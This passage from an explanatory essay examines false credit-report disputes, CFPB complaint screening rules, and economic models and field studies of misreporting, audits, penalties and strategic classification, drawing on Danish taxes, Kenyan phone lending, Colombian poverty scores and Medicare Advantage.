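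In December she tried again by certified mail and included a letter in which the loan's account manager said that Sheppard was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. In a follow-up, ProPublica (2026) reported that TransUnion had settled soon after the first article, while Equifax and Experian were still denying her allegations in court.

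Equifax had also told her that the debt was hers. It was already under the consent order then, but it still had several months to make many of the changes.

### The 2026 complaint rules

The CFPB also screens complaints before they reach the bureaus. Between October 2021 and September 2022, it received nearly a million complaints about credit reporting but sent only about 565,000 to companies, largely because it held back those it believed came from third parties hiding their involvement. In 2026 it began making people click through three pages of warnings before complaining about any financial product, as Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reported on 5 February. The warnings tell people with a credit report error to dispute it with the bureau first. They must then wait until 45 days have passed or the bureau has finished, and sign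 an attestation, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. About a week before the pages appeared, the bureaus' trade association had asked for a prominent notice.

The CFPB presents it as a legal requirement that people dispute an entry with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. Consumer advocates and lawyers told Money that no law stops people from complaining to the agency first, and they seem to have the better argument. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires bureaus to review forwarded complaints from people who appear to have disputed the entry already, but that requirement doesn't forbid anyone else to complain.

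The rule is a weak defence against false requests. Filing a dispute is free, so a credit repair company can file one, wait 45 days and then complain. The wait may also be too long for a person who is about to lose a mortgage. But the rule keeps a bureau from having to handle the same problem through two channels at once, and many errors should never need to reach a regulator.

The rule also depends on someone being able to tell whether an earlier dispute exists. Since 2020, about 90% of people complaining about the bureaus have said they had already tried to resolve the problem. According to the CFPB's December 2025 report, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian's rate reached the share of consumers reporting an earlier attempt in 2024, and then usually exceeded it.

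Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions. The CFPB asks people whether they have tried to fix the problem with the company, and a phone call might count. It asks the bureaus whether they have a record of the person disputing this particular issue. But that can't explain why TransUnion's rate jumped from about 5% to 30% during 2022 while consumers' answers barely changed. In its 2023 report, the CFPB thought inaccurate answers from the bureaus might be the more likely explanation.

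The agency is considering a new response that would let bureaus return complaints from people who have not disputed first. If TransUnion relied on its own records, it could return roughly two thirds of the complaints from people who say they have already tried to dispute. Some of those people may have sent a letter that the bureau threw away as third-party mail, in which case it would be rejecting their complaints because of its own mistake.

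The CFPB also tightened its identity checks. Since mid-May 2026, people have had to register an account with their name, date of birth, email address and phone number. They confirm the email address and phone number with codes. RMAI, a trade group for companies that buy and collect debts, said that existing accounts were exempt when the agency introduced the codes. On 24 June, the agency announced plans to validate addresses too, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

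Codes should make it more expensive for one operator to file thousands of complaints under invented names. They will not stop borrowers from denying debts they owe, or credit repair companies from filing complaints when customers read them the code. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the bureaus' trade association also wants a limit on complaints per phone number. That would hinder bulk filing but could also block complaints from relatives who share a phone.

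None of these checks would have helped Sheppard, who needed somebody to read her letter. She had disputed the loan twice before she complained, and she could presumably have entered a code.

Confirming who sent a request also does not ensure that the bureau changes the right file. Lorena Halseth of South Carolina sent the three bureaus her mother's death certificate so they would close her mother's file. According to Money, they marked Halseth herself as dead, even though the two women had different names and Social Security numbers. She found out when she tried to buy a car, and she had been trying to undo the error for at least eight months when Money published her story.

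The June announcement included a new manual on how companies should label their responses. The manual should make the bureaus easier to compare in future, but changes in relief rates from mid-2026 onwards may reflect the new definitions rather than better or worse treatment of people who complain.

### False identity-theft claims

The fast identity-theft block gives some borrowers a reason to deny debts they owe. The CFPB says that many people who complained about inaccurate information in 2025 blamed identity theft or fraud and cited or attached police reports or Federal Trade Commission identity-theft reports. Those documents mostly record what the person told the authorities, so a borrower who regrets a loan can submit the same form as a victim.

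Some credit repair companies have allegedly filed fake identity-theft reports in bulk. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission sued one of them, Turbo Solutions of Texas, accusing it of filing such reports for its customers. A case like this shows that the tactic exists, but not how common it is.

According to the annual report for 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the person of fraud, either with a financial product or in the complaint itself. That is nearly 8% of all the complaints the CFPB sent out. A single credit bureau, which the agency did not name, accounted for more than 90% of the returned complaints, so the total mostly reflects one company's suspicions. The other two bureaus and thousands of other companies together returned fewer than 47,000.

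Fraudsters have no obvious reason to target one bureau so heavily, since lenders use all three. The figure therefore mainly reflects how readily that bureau suspected fraud. It may have rejected genuine victims or caught false claims that the others missed. The returned complaints do not appear in the public database, so outsiders cannot check which happened.

### How many requests are false

In *Bad Data, Bad Analysis, Bad Results* (January 2022), AFSA, a lenders' trade association, urged the CFPB to find out how many disputes and complaints had no merit. In its latest annual report, the agency blames "bad actors" for flooding the system, but it counts only suspected cases and does not estimate the share of requests that are false.

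The results of investigations don't show how many disputes were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bureau receives 1,000 disputes, changes 500 entries and verifies the other 500. If 700 of the disputes were true, the bureau might have accepted 450 of them along with 50 false ones, and wrongly refused the other 250 true ones. If only 300 were true, it might have accepted 250 of them along with 250 false ones, and so wrongly changed 250 accurate entries. The published figures would be the same in both cases.

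The Federal Trade Commission's accuracy study is still the closest thing to a measurement of how many correction requests are false. At least 14% of the participants who disputed something later accepted that the record was right. They were volunteers with a trained helper, so the share could easily be higher among ordinary disputes, and it is probably much higher among letters from credit repair companies.

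Some requests are neither true nor false. The CFPB describes people who object to bureaus collecting their data at all, and others who demand that a debt collector produce the original "wet ink" contract. Someone who demands the contract may owe the full amount but has not necessarily denied it. Counting these requests as lies would exaggerate the number of false requests, and counting them as corrections would make the bureaus look worse than they are.

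Clyburn proposed that the CFPB audit a random sample of the disputes that bureaus had discarded as third-party mail, and perhaps a sample of completed investigations. Such an audit would be well worth doing, provided the auditors checked each disputed entry against original documents such as the loan application and bank statements. If they only checked whether the bureau had followed a reasonable procedure, they still wouldn't know how many disputes were true.

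## Formal models of false corrections, checks and penalties

Even without knowing how many correction requests are false, a lender can ask which rules would make lying worthwhile. Economists and computer scientists study this question with mathematical models in which people lie whenever they benefit from it.

### A published rule and the people it judges

Much of the computer science builds on *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). One of its examples is a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to help choose pupils, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with cheap, unread books, and the number is no longer useful.

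The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that maps any set of facts x to +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant can then replace x with other facts y, at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant changes the facts only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants the rule's verdict on the changed facts to match the right verdict on the original ones, and it chooses f with Contestant's response in mind.

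Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone who earns at least $40,000. Approval is worth $500 to an applicant, and each $1,000 of exaggerated income takes effort worth $100, so applicants will exaggerate by up to $5,000. If the lender approves everyone who reports at least $40,000, it will accept people who earn as little as $35,000. If it raises the cutoff to $45,000, the right people get loans, but those who earn between $40,000 and $45,000 have to lie to get them, and the lender refuses an honest applicant who earns $42,000.

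Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, show that stricter rules of this kind help the institution at the expense of the people it judges. They measure the harm by the least effort a qualified person needs to be accepted. For the applicant who earns $42,000, that effort costs $300.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly ideal rule when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change is a value attached to the new facts minus a value attached to the old ones. Buying books is an example. But *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that with separable costs, moving between any two sets of facts must be free in at least one direction. That is plausible when income is the only fact, since understating it is easy. It is much less plausible when one applicant has a high income and a new job and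 another has a low income and a long work history, because one of them would have to be able to adopt the other's record for free.

For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

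### Three changes that look the same

A lender that receives a request to change an income from $30,000 to $45,000 could be looking at any of these:

| | True income before | Income on file before | True income after | Income on file after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Real improvement | $30,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Repair of an error | $45,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |

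*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models misreporting and real improvement. Improvement changes the applicant's chance of repaying but misreporting does not, and the lender sees only the reported facts. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish misreporting, improvement and repair by their effect on the decision. Misreporting turns a correct refusal into a wrong approval, improvement turns a correct refusal into a correct approval, and repair turns a wrong refusal into a correct approval.

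Hardt and colleagues' model leaves out corrections of real errors because it assumes that every record starts out accurate. A lender that designed its defences on that assumption would treat every change in an applicant's favour as gaming, including changes that fix the lender's own mistakes.

### Relying less on data that people can change

A lender could also give less weight to data that people can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) calculates how much less. In its model, each applicant has a true value η and a gaming ability γ. The lender sees x = η + mβγ, where β is the weight it puts on the data and m is how easy the data is to manipulate. Applicants therefore inflate the data more when the lender gives it more weight.

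People exaggerate by different amounts, so the lender cannot recover their true values by subtracting the same amount from every report. A reported 60 may come from an honest person whose true value is 60 or from a skilled exaggerator whose true value is 50.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical case, m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the lender adjusts for average exaggeration, its expected squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from responding too little to real differences between people, and the second comes from responding to differences in gaming ability.

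| How the lender treats the data | Weight β | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps re-estimating the weight until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 is right for the data that people produce in response to it, but Frankel and Kartik prove that the lender does better with a lower weight. A small reduction loses very little accuracy, and it makes the data more reliable because people have less reason to exaggerate.

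The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once people have adapted to 0.59, the data they produce would justify a weight of 0.74. By Frankel and Kartik's formulas, switching would cut the error to 0.26 at first, then raise it to 0.37 once people noticed. A bank with many competitors may not be able to keep the lower weight, since its rivals would put more weight on the same data.

The result covers only linear rules, and it can reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability itself, as a college might if it wants students who are good at preparing for tests. Frankel and Kartik also suggest relying more on facts that are harder to manipulate. A credit score might give more weight to the length of a person's credit history and less to how much of their credit limit they use.

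Weighting every correction by 0.59 would make a true $10,000 increase in income count as only $5,900. Discounting only unverified corrections would be fairer.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

Some people can improve how they look on paper much more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models two groups that differ in this way and a decision-maker that must use the same rule for both. It shows that the only mistakes any sensible cutoff makes are accepting unqualified people from the group that finds this easier and refusing qualified people from the group that finds it harder.

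Suppose group A can add $1,000 of false income for $100, as before, but group B has to pay $250. Members of B will then exaggerate by at most $2,000. The ideal cutoff would be $45,000 for A and $42,000 for B. If the lender compromises on a single cutoff of $44,000, it accepts members of A who earn $39,000 and refuses members of B who earn $41,000. People who will not lie do worst, because the lender refuses them unless they really earn $44,000.

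Hu and colleagues also found that subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave its members worse off. Suppose the lender mainly wants to avoid refusing qualified people and sets the cutoff at $42,000. A subsidy then halves group B's costs to $125, so its members can exaggerate by up to $4,000. The lender can now raise the cutoff to $44,000 without refusing any qualified member of B. Only the lender gains from this change. Nearly all the members of B who earn between $40,000 and $44,000 have to spend more than before to get the same loan, and members of A who earn between $37,000 and $39,000 lose theirs.

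Help with corrections can avoid this problem if it is useful only to people who are telling the truth. For example, fetching an applicant's payroll record directly from the employer makes it easier to submit a true correction but not a false one.

### How often to check

A higher cutoff hurts honest people whether or not anybody lies, whereas checking requests can target the lies. Suppose a person gains g from a false correction that succeeds, the lender checks a random share q of requests, and anyone it catches lying gets nothing and loses a further F. The average gain from lying is then (1 − q)g − qF, which is zero or negative when q is at least g/(g + F).

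If the check catches only a share d of the lies it examines, qd has to reach that level instead. For a false correction worth $1,000, the lender has to check this share of requests:

| Penalty F | Check catches every lie | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | Cannot deter lying |
| $1,000 | 50% | 100% |
| $4,000 | 20% | 40% |
| $19,000 | 5% | 10% |

Credit reporting is close to the top row, because a rejected dispute usually costs the person nothing.

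Honest people can fail a check too, which matters when weighing the lender's apparent savings in the bottom row. Suppose the check that catches half of lies also wrongly fails 5% of true corrections. With a $4,000 penalty and 40% of requests checked, 2% of honest people lose the penalty plus the $1,000 correction, or $5,000 each. That averages $100 per honest request. With a $19,000 penalty and 10% checked, 0.5% of honest people lose $20,000 each, which also averages $100.

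If e is the share of true corrections that wrongly fail, the average burden at the minimum checking rate is always g × e/d. Raising the penalty and checking less often therefore puts the same total burden on fewer people. To reduce the total burden, the lender needs a more accurate check. For instance, it could penalise only people it can prove lied, and refuse those whose evidence falls short without penalising them. This reduces the burden if it lowers e by a larger proportion than d.

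Penalties can also discourage people from requesting small but true corrections. With a $4,000 penalty, someone whose correction is worth only $80 would lose slightly, on average, by requesting it. Chen and colleagues favour subsidies for real improvement partly because large fines can fall on truthful people. Large fines are also hard to collect. Someone who lies to get a small loan probably does not have $19,000, and a penalty they cannot pay may not deter them.

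### Choosing whom to check

Most lenders and agencies can check only some of the requests they receive. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies how an agency should use a limited number of audits. Its examples include housing for homeless people, where the agency combines government records with what applicants say about matters such as drug use. If the benefit is worth 1, the fine is c and the chance of an audit is φ, an applicant who lies gains 1 − (1 + c)φ on average. This gives the same condition as before, with g = 1 and F = c.

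They first consider a benefit that goes to everybody whose score is above a threshold. The agency should not audit reports that its own data prove, and it should always audit reports that its data show to be impossible. Every other report that could have put somebody over the threshold should have the same chance of an audit. If the agency audited one kind of report less often than another, liars would switch to that kind.

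If an agency has 200 audits and 1,000 such unproven reports, each report has a 20% chance of an audit. For a benefit worth $1,000, a $4,000 fine is enough to deter false reports. If employers' payroll records confirm 500 of the reports, the chance for the rest rises to 40%, and a $1,500 fine is enough. Payroll records are third-party records, meaning data about a person from a source that does not gain from the decision. If cheap writing tools instead double the number of unproven reports to 2,000, the chance falls to 10%, and the agency would need a $9,000 fine.

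Estornell and colleagues call the reports "suspicious" only because the claim would help the person and nothing yet confirms it. The credit bureaus' filters used a very different test of suspicion, based on matching envelopes and wording.

Equal treatment is best here because every successful lie has the same value. When the stakes differ, bigger claims should be checked more often. With a $4,000 penalty and checks that always detect lies, deterring a false correction worth $10,000 would take about a 71% chance of a check.

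Audits are harder to plan when only the highest-scoring applicants get places, because the value of a lie depends on what everyone else reports, and a place taken from a liar goes to the next person in line. Estornell and colleagues proved that finding the best audit policy is NP-hard in this case. But auditing the winners at random is enough to deter lying if the number of audits multiplied by 1 + c is at least the number of places, where c is the fine divided by the value of a place. If there are 100 places and c is 4, 20 audits are enough.

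Estornell and colleagues show that without audits, the only way to keep people honest is to ignore what they report about themselves. The lender in Frankel and Kartik's model can still give manipulable data a weight of 0.59 because people there exaggerate only to a limited extent, whereas in Estornell and colleagues' model lying has no downside unless someone catches it.

### Paying for evidence

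Economists use the term "costly state verification" for situations in which one side knows a fact and the other has to pay to find it out. In the classic case, a business owner owes money to an investor who cannot see the firm's profits. The investor should inspect the books only when the owner claims to be unable to pay in full.

A lender can usually accept a correction that makes an applicant look worse without verifying the new information, and verify only corrections that make the applicant look better. It still has to confirm who is asking, because an impostor may want to harm the applicant.

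Suppose a check costs $50, always finds the truth, and saves the lender $2,000 whenever it catches a false correction. Checks then pay for themselves if more than 2.5% of requests are false. But if checks deter false requests, that share may fall below 2.5%, and a manager who looks only at what the checks find will want to stop checking. False requests would then return. The lender therefore has to commit to checks that look wasteful afterwards, much as Frankel and Kartik's lender has to commit to a weight that looks too low.

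Models of hard evidence assume that a person with a true claim can show something that a liar cannot, such as a bank receipt. Suppose a lender receives 600 true correction requests and 400 false ones, and everyone with a true request has a receipt. The lender can accept the 600 with receipts and refuse the other 400, making no mistakes and fining nobody.

The method becomes less accurate when some honest people have no document. If only 480 of the 600 have a receipt, the lender wrongly refuses the other 120. The person who could not prove their date of birth to Germany's Federal Administrative Court may have been in that position.

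Forgery does more damage. If a convincing fake receipt costs $50 and a false correction is worth $1,000, all 400 liars will buy a fake. The lender then accepts 480 true requests and 400 false ones, and refuses only the 120 honest people who have no receipt. A receipt is no longer evidence that a request is true, and requiring one adds a $50 cost to lying, as in Hardt and colleagues' model.

Checking documents with whoever issued them can restore their value as evidence. To make the $50 fake unprofitable, the lender would have to detect 95% of forgeries if there were no penalty, but only 19% if the penalty were $4,000. But if an employer or bank can confirm the fact directly, the lender may not need the applicant's copy, and some honest people without documents could get their records corrected.

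### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Many organisations try to prevent gaming by keeping their decision rules secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, since details can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. However, they accept that a good rule may sometimes depend on secrecy.

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy often does more to protect the organisation than to protect the accuracy of its decisions. Publishing a poor rule invites complaints, lawsuits and demands for expensive improvements. While the rule stays secret, much of the harm from its mistakes falls on the people the organisation wrongly refuses. The organisation therefore has reason to exaggerate the danger of gaming.

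They argue that a disclosure can lead to serious gaming only under four conditions:

- The rule uses an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
- People can change the facts disclosed.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change does not make people more eligible in reality.

People cannot change their age or their past criminal record, for instance, so disclosing that a rule uses them creates little risk.

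As a first step, Cofone and Strandburg would require organisations to publish how often their rules wrongly approve and wrongly refuse people in different groups. They think very accurate rules are usually hard to game. For example, a charity could safely announce that it hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, because few would do that just to get the job. Very inaccurate rules are not worth protecting. For rules in between, they would be suspicious of an organisation that tolerates many wrong approvals but says it needs secrecy to prevent gaming.

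The best reply is that a rule may be accurate only because it is secret. Applicants might report their years in a job honestly while they don't know that a lender uses the figure, and start lying once they find out. Error rates measured before the disclosure would not reveal this. Cofone and Strandburg recognise a version of the problem: police who know a gang's hideout can identify its members by watching who goes in, until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best option for society, because a better one would cost too much.

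Chen and colleagues' model supports part of this reply. A lender can advise rejected applicants on what would get them approved, but some applicants share the advice, and others copy the successful profile without changing anything real. In many cases the lender does best by withholding advice from most or all applicants, so secrecy can be a sincere defence against gaming. But secrecy also makes approval harder to get for applicants overall, often hurts disadvantaged groups most, and leads some people who could have improved honestly to lie instead. These harms are a good reason not to let the lender alone decide what to disclose.

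Openness and security conflict less over corrections than this debate suggests. To correct a file, people need to see what information it contains and where that information came from, which helps a liar much less than knowing how the rule weighs each fact. Random checks do not require a secret policy either. In Estornell and colleagues' model, the agency announces its audit policy in advance, and applicants still cannot tell whether it will audit them.

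A public rule can also make the decision itself partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies this approach. Suppose the lender in the first example raises the chance of approval steadily from zero at a reported income of $37,000 to 100% at $43,000. Each extra $1,000 is then worth about $83 to an applicant but costs $100 to fake, so nobody exaggerates. The drawback is that two people with identical incomes can get different answers, which would be hard to justify to the one refused.

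### People who do not calculate

All these models assume that people know the rules and respond in whatever way benefits them most. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption describes real behaviour poorly. In the lending example, it implies that everyone who earns between $40,000 and $45,000 would report exactly $45,000. They propose a model in which people respond with some error.

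Hardt and colleagues tested their method when its assumptions were somewhat wrong. They used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and let the spammers game the system more or less than the theory predicted. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. This is encouraging for spam filters, but a professional spammer probably resembles the calculating player in the model much more than somebody disputing a bill does.

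The threat of a fine does little to deter people who are honestly mistaken, as some participants in the Federal Trade Commission's accuracy study were, because they expect to pass the check. A lender that fined everyone whose correction turned out to be false would punish many people who had not lied.

The models also cannot show how many people would lie if they had the chance, and whether a checking policy is worthwhile or harmful can depend on that number. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 requests, checks 20% of them, and wrongly fails 5% of the true ones it checks. The policy penalises about ten honest people, whether it deters 50 people who would otherwise have lied or only five.

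## Field evidence on misreporting and on who must prove the error

Tax offices are well placed to measure how much people misreport when money depends on it, because they can audit people at random and compare each person's declaration with what the auditors find.

### Danish taxpayers and their employers' records

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studies a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

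Danish employers, banks and other institutions report most income directly to the tax authority. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, these third-party records cover 95% of all income. People evaded tax on 0.3% of the income covered by these records, compared with 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Together, these figures imply that about 2% of all income escaped tax, and that nearly nine tenths of that income had no third-party record. The 37% is a share of income, not the share of self-employed people who cheat.

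NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) summarises the researchers' conclusion that rich countries have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat. The comparison between 0.3% and 37% cannot establish that by itself, because nobody randomly chose which income employers would report. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, and their accounts are harder to get right. Auditors may also miss wages that an employer paid in cash and neither side declared.

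But the randomised part of the experiment supports the conclusion. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared. If people had been hiding much of that income, the threat of an audit should have led them to declare more of it.

For a lender, the Danish results support Estornell and colleagues' advice to save audits for claims that no outside record confirms. They do not establish who is right when a person says the payroll record is wrong. People rarely contradict their employer's figures when they know they would be caught, so those who do may well have found a real error. The lender then needs a second source, such as the person's bank deposits. Asking the employer to read out the same payroll entry would repeat the mistake MBNA's staff made with Linda Johnson's account.

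### Errors on pre-filled tax returns

Denmark and several other countries use third-party records to fill in people's tax returns, then ask them to correct any errors. These errors can cost people money or save it, so researchers can test directly whether people are more likely to correct the errors that hurt them than the ones that help them.

In laboratory experiments published in 2021 as *Less Cheating?*, Fochmann, Müller and Overesch found that people reported more honestly on correctly pre-filled forms than on blank ones. The improvement disappeared when the form understated a person's income, an error in their favour. Leaving a convenient mistake alone probably feels less dishonest than typing in a false number. The stakes were small, and a real taxpayer might fear an audit more, but the result suggests that asking people to confirm their data is a poor way to find errors that benefit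 them.

People do not reliably fix errors that hurt them either. *Evidence on Unclaimed Charitable Contributions from the Introduction of Third-Party Information Reporting* uses a Danish reform to study donations that people could have deducted from their taxable income but did not. Someone who leaves an error uncorrected may therefore not have noticed it, or may have decided that a small deduction wasn't worth the trouble.

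### Paying Kenyans to use their phones like rich people

Some automated decisions rely on what people do instead of what they report. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built a similar app and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people directly.

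In the first weeks, some participants received a payment that did not depend on how they used their phones, so that the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. Others received a randomly chosen offer for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text message sent. Later, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income or some other characteristic. The researchers randomly chose who saw the exact formula and who knew only the goal.

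The single-behaviour offers showed how easily people could change each kind of data. The number of texts they sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Ease also varied between participants, with someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The researchers used these results to build a formula that allowed for manipulation. In their model, changing a behaviour by an amount z costs a person ½cz², so a payment of β per action leads to a change of β/c. The value of c was about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for outgoing calls. The standard formula for estimating income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and paid 0.625 cents for each call. Under the model, an average person would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week but making only 1.3 more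 calls.

The new formula cut the deduction per text to 0.107 cents and ignored texts received, which are also easy to manipulate. It kept most of the payment for calls. This applies Frankel and Kartik's argument for relying less on manipulable data to each kind of data separately.

The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the characteristics it guessed.

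| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Formula that expects manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. Switching to the new formula at the same time limited the increase to about 9%. Among participants who saw the formula, the new one was 11% more accurate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the income challenge alone, the advantage was about 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

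Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well against ordinary participants. When they couldn't see it, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that paid more, compared with 75.4% when they could. Secrecy can fail against a determined fraudster. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

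The experiment was a hard test of the formulas in one respect, because phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income to begin with. It was an easy test in other respects, because each formula used at most three behaviours and nobody had to repay anything. The participants also didn't lie, since any extra calls they made were real, even though their income stayed the same. A false correction request takes almost no effort, because the person only has to type in a higher income.

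Measuring these costs took months of payments, which few organisations could copy. In an online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) report a cheaper approach of asking people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. In a simulation, a formula based on these guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement for income but none for intelligence.

### How Colombia's poverty scores were caught out

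People sometimes benefit from false records that someone else created. In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide which families could join social programmes. Municipal staff interviewed families about their housing, education and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

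In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave the scoring formula to municipal officials. From 1998, the records showed a sharp break at the cutoff of 47, with many more people just below it than just above. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, showed no such break, so a change in the economy was an unlikely explanation.

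A break like this is good evidence of cheating but does not show who cheated. Suppose 1,000 families have scores between 45 and 47 when the surveys would predict 700. About 300 of the scores are probably false, but a clerk could not tell from any one file whether its score was false.

Camacho and Conover therefore looked for other signs of cheating. When they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so most of the cheating was in the answers rather than the calculation. They also looked for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month, and flagged about 415,000 people in the places where this was most common. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

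One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave each of them a score of 31. Their records all listed the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk. This is far stronger evidence of manipulation than the matching envelopes and wording that American credit bureaus use to reject disputes, because thousands of honest families would not all have the same earnings and possessions. The staff names, a simple form of provenance, also point to officials as the source of the false answers.

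Officials had a motive, because mayors could win votes by getting more families into the programmes. The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, and there were signs that it was smaller where more people read newspapers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, cites an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

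The municipal interview therefore looked like a third-party record but wasn't one in practice, because the mayor's party could gain from a low score. The same problem could arise if a lender accepted income confirmations from a car dealer who earns a commission on each loan. Families sometimes cheated too, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing children. In an Indonesian study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey.

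Releasing the formula probably made the cheating much easier, since officials could now work out which answers would bring a family below 47. But around the same time, the public was learning that an interview alone did not qualify a family for benefits, so officials also had more reason to lower scores.

### Telling a false change from a real one

Investigators could see from Colombia's surveys what honest data looked like. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar comparison data to estimate how much of what somebody reports is false, even if some of the facts have really changed.

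Their main example is Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which the government pays private insurers to cover older people. The government pays more for sicker patients, so insurers can gain by recording illnesses that patients do not have. If an insurer records more illness than the government's own plan does, the insurer may be lying, or its doctors may be finding illnesses that others missed.

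The method relies on the fact that an invented illness has no effect on a patient's health. Suppose that in accurate data, 30% of patients with a certain illness die within a year, compared with 10% of similar patients without it, so the illness raises the death rate by 20 percentage points. An insurer reports that 100 of its patients have the illness, but only 25 of them die within a year. The gap between them and similar patients without the diagnosis is 15 points instead of 20, so the estimated share of false diagnoses is (20 − 15)/20, or 25%. At the same death rates, 75 patients with the illness and 25 without it would produce 22.5 + 2.5 = 25 deaths, which matches the insurer's total.

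The general estimate is (τ′ − τ)/δ′, where τ′ is the effect that the honest data predict for the patients with a reported diagnosis, τ is the gap for those patients in the insurer's own data, and δ′ is the predicted effect for the insurer's other patients. In the example, τ′ and δ′ are both 20 points.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- There is a set of data from people who had no reason to lie.
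- The fact has the same effect on the outcome in both sets of data, once similar people are compared.
- The data include everything that affects both the fact and the outcome.
- People misreport only in the direction that pays.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend, and no statistical test can confirm it. An insurer would probably add false diagnoses to the records of patients who already look unwell, because that attracts less suspicion. Suppose the 25 patients with false diagnoses have a 20% chance of dying instead of 10%, for reasons the data don't show. The insurer then has 27.5 deaths on average, and the method estimates that 12.5% of the diagnoses are false, half the true figure.

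Zapzalka and colleagues first tested the method on partly simulated loan data. They took the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 credit card customers and simulated whether each was employed, whether they lied about it and how they fared afterwards. The method recovered the true rate of lying, even when many of the simulated applicants had really found jobs. The simulation was designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, so this result confirms that the calculation works when those assumptions hold.

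The Medicare test used real claims from people who had switched from the government's plan to a private insurer, so their earlier diagnoses were made when nobody gained by exaggerating them. The estimated rate of misreporting was close to zero for two diagnoses that did not affect payments and clearly above zero for two that raised them. Experts had long suspected insurers of overreporting one of the diagnoses that raised payments, a form of malnutrition. These results are encouraging, but nobody checked the patients' records to find out how many of the diagnoses were false.

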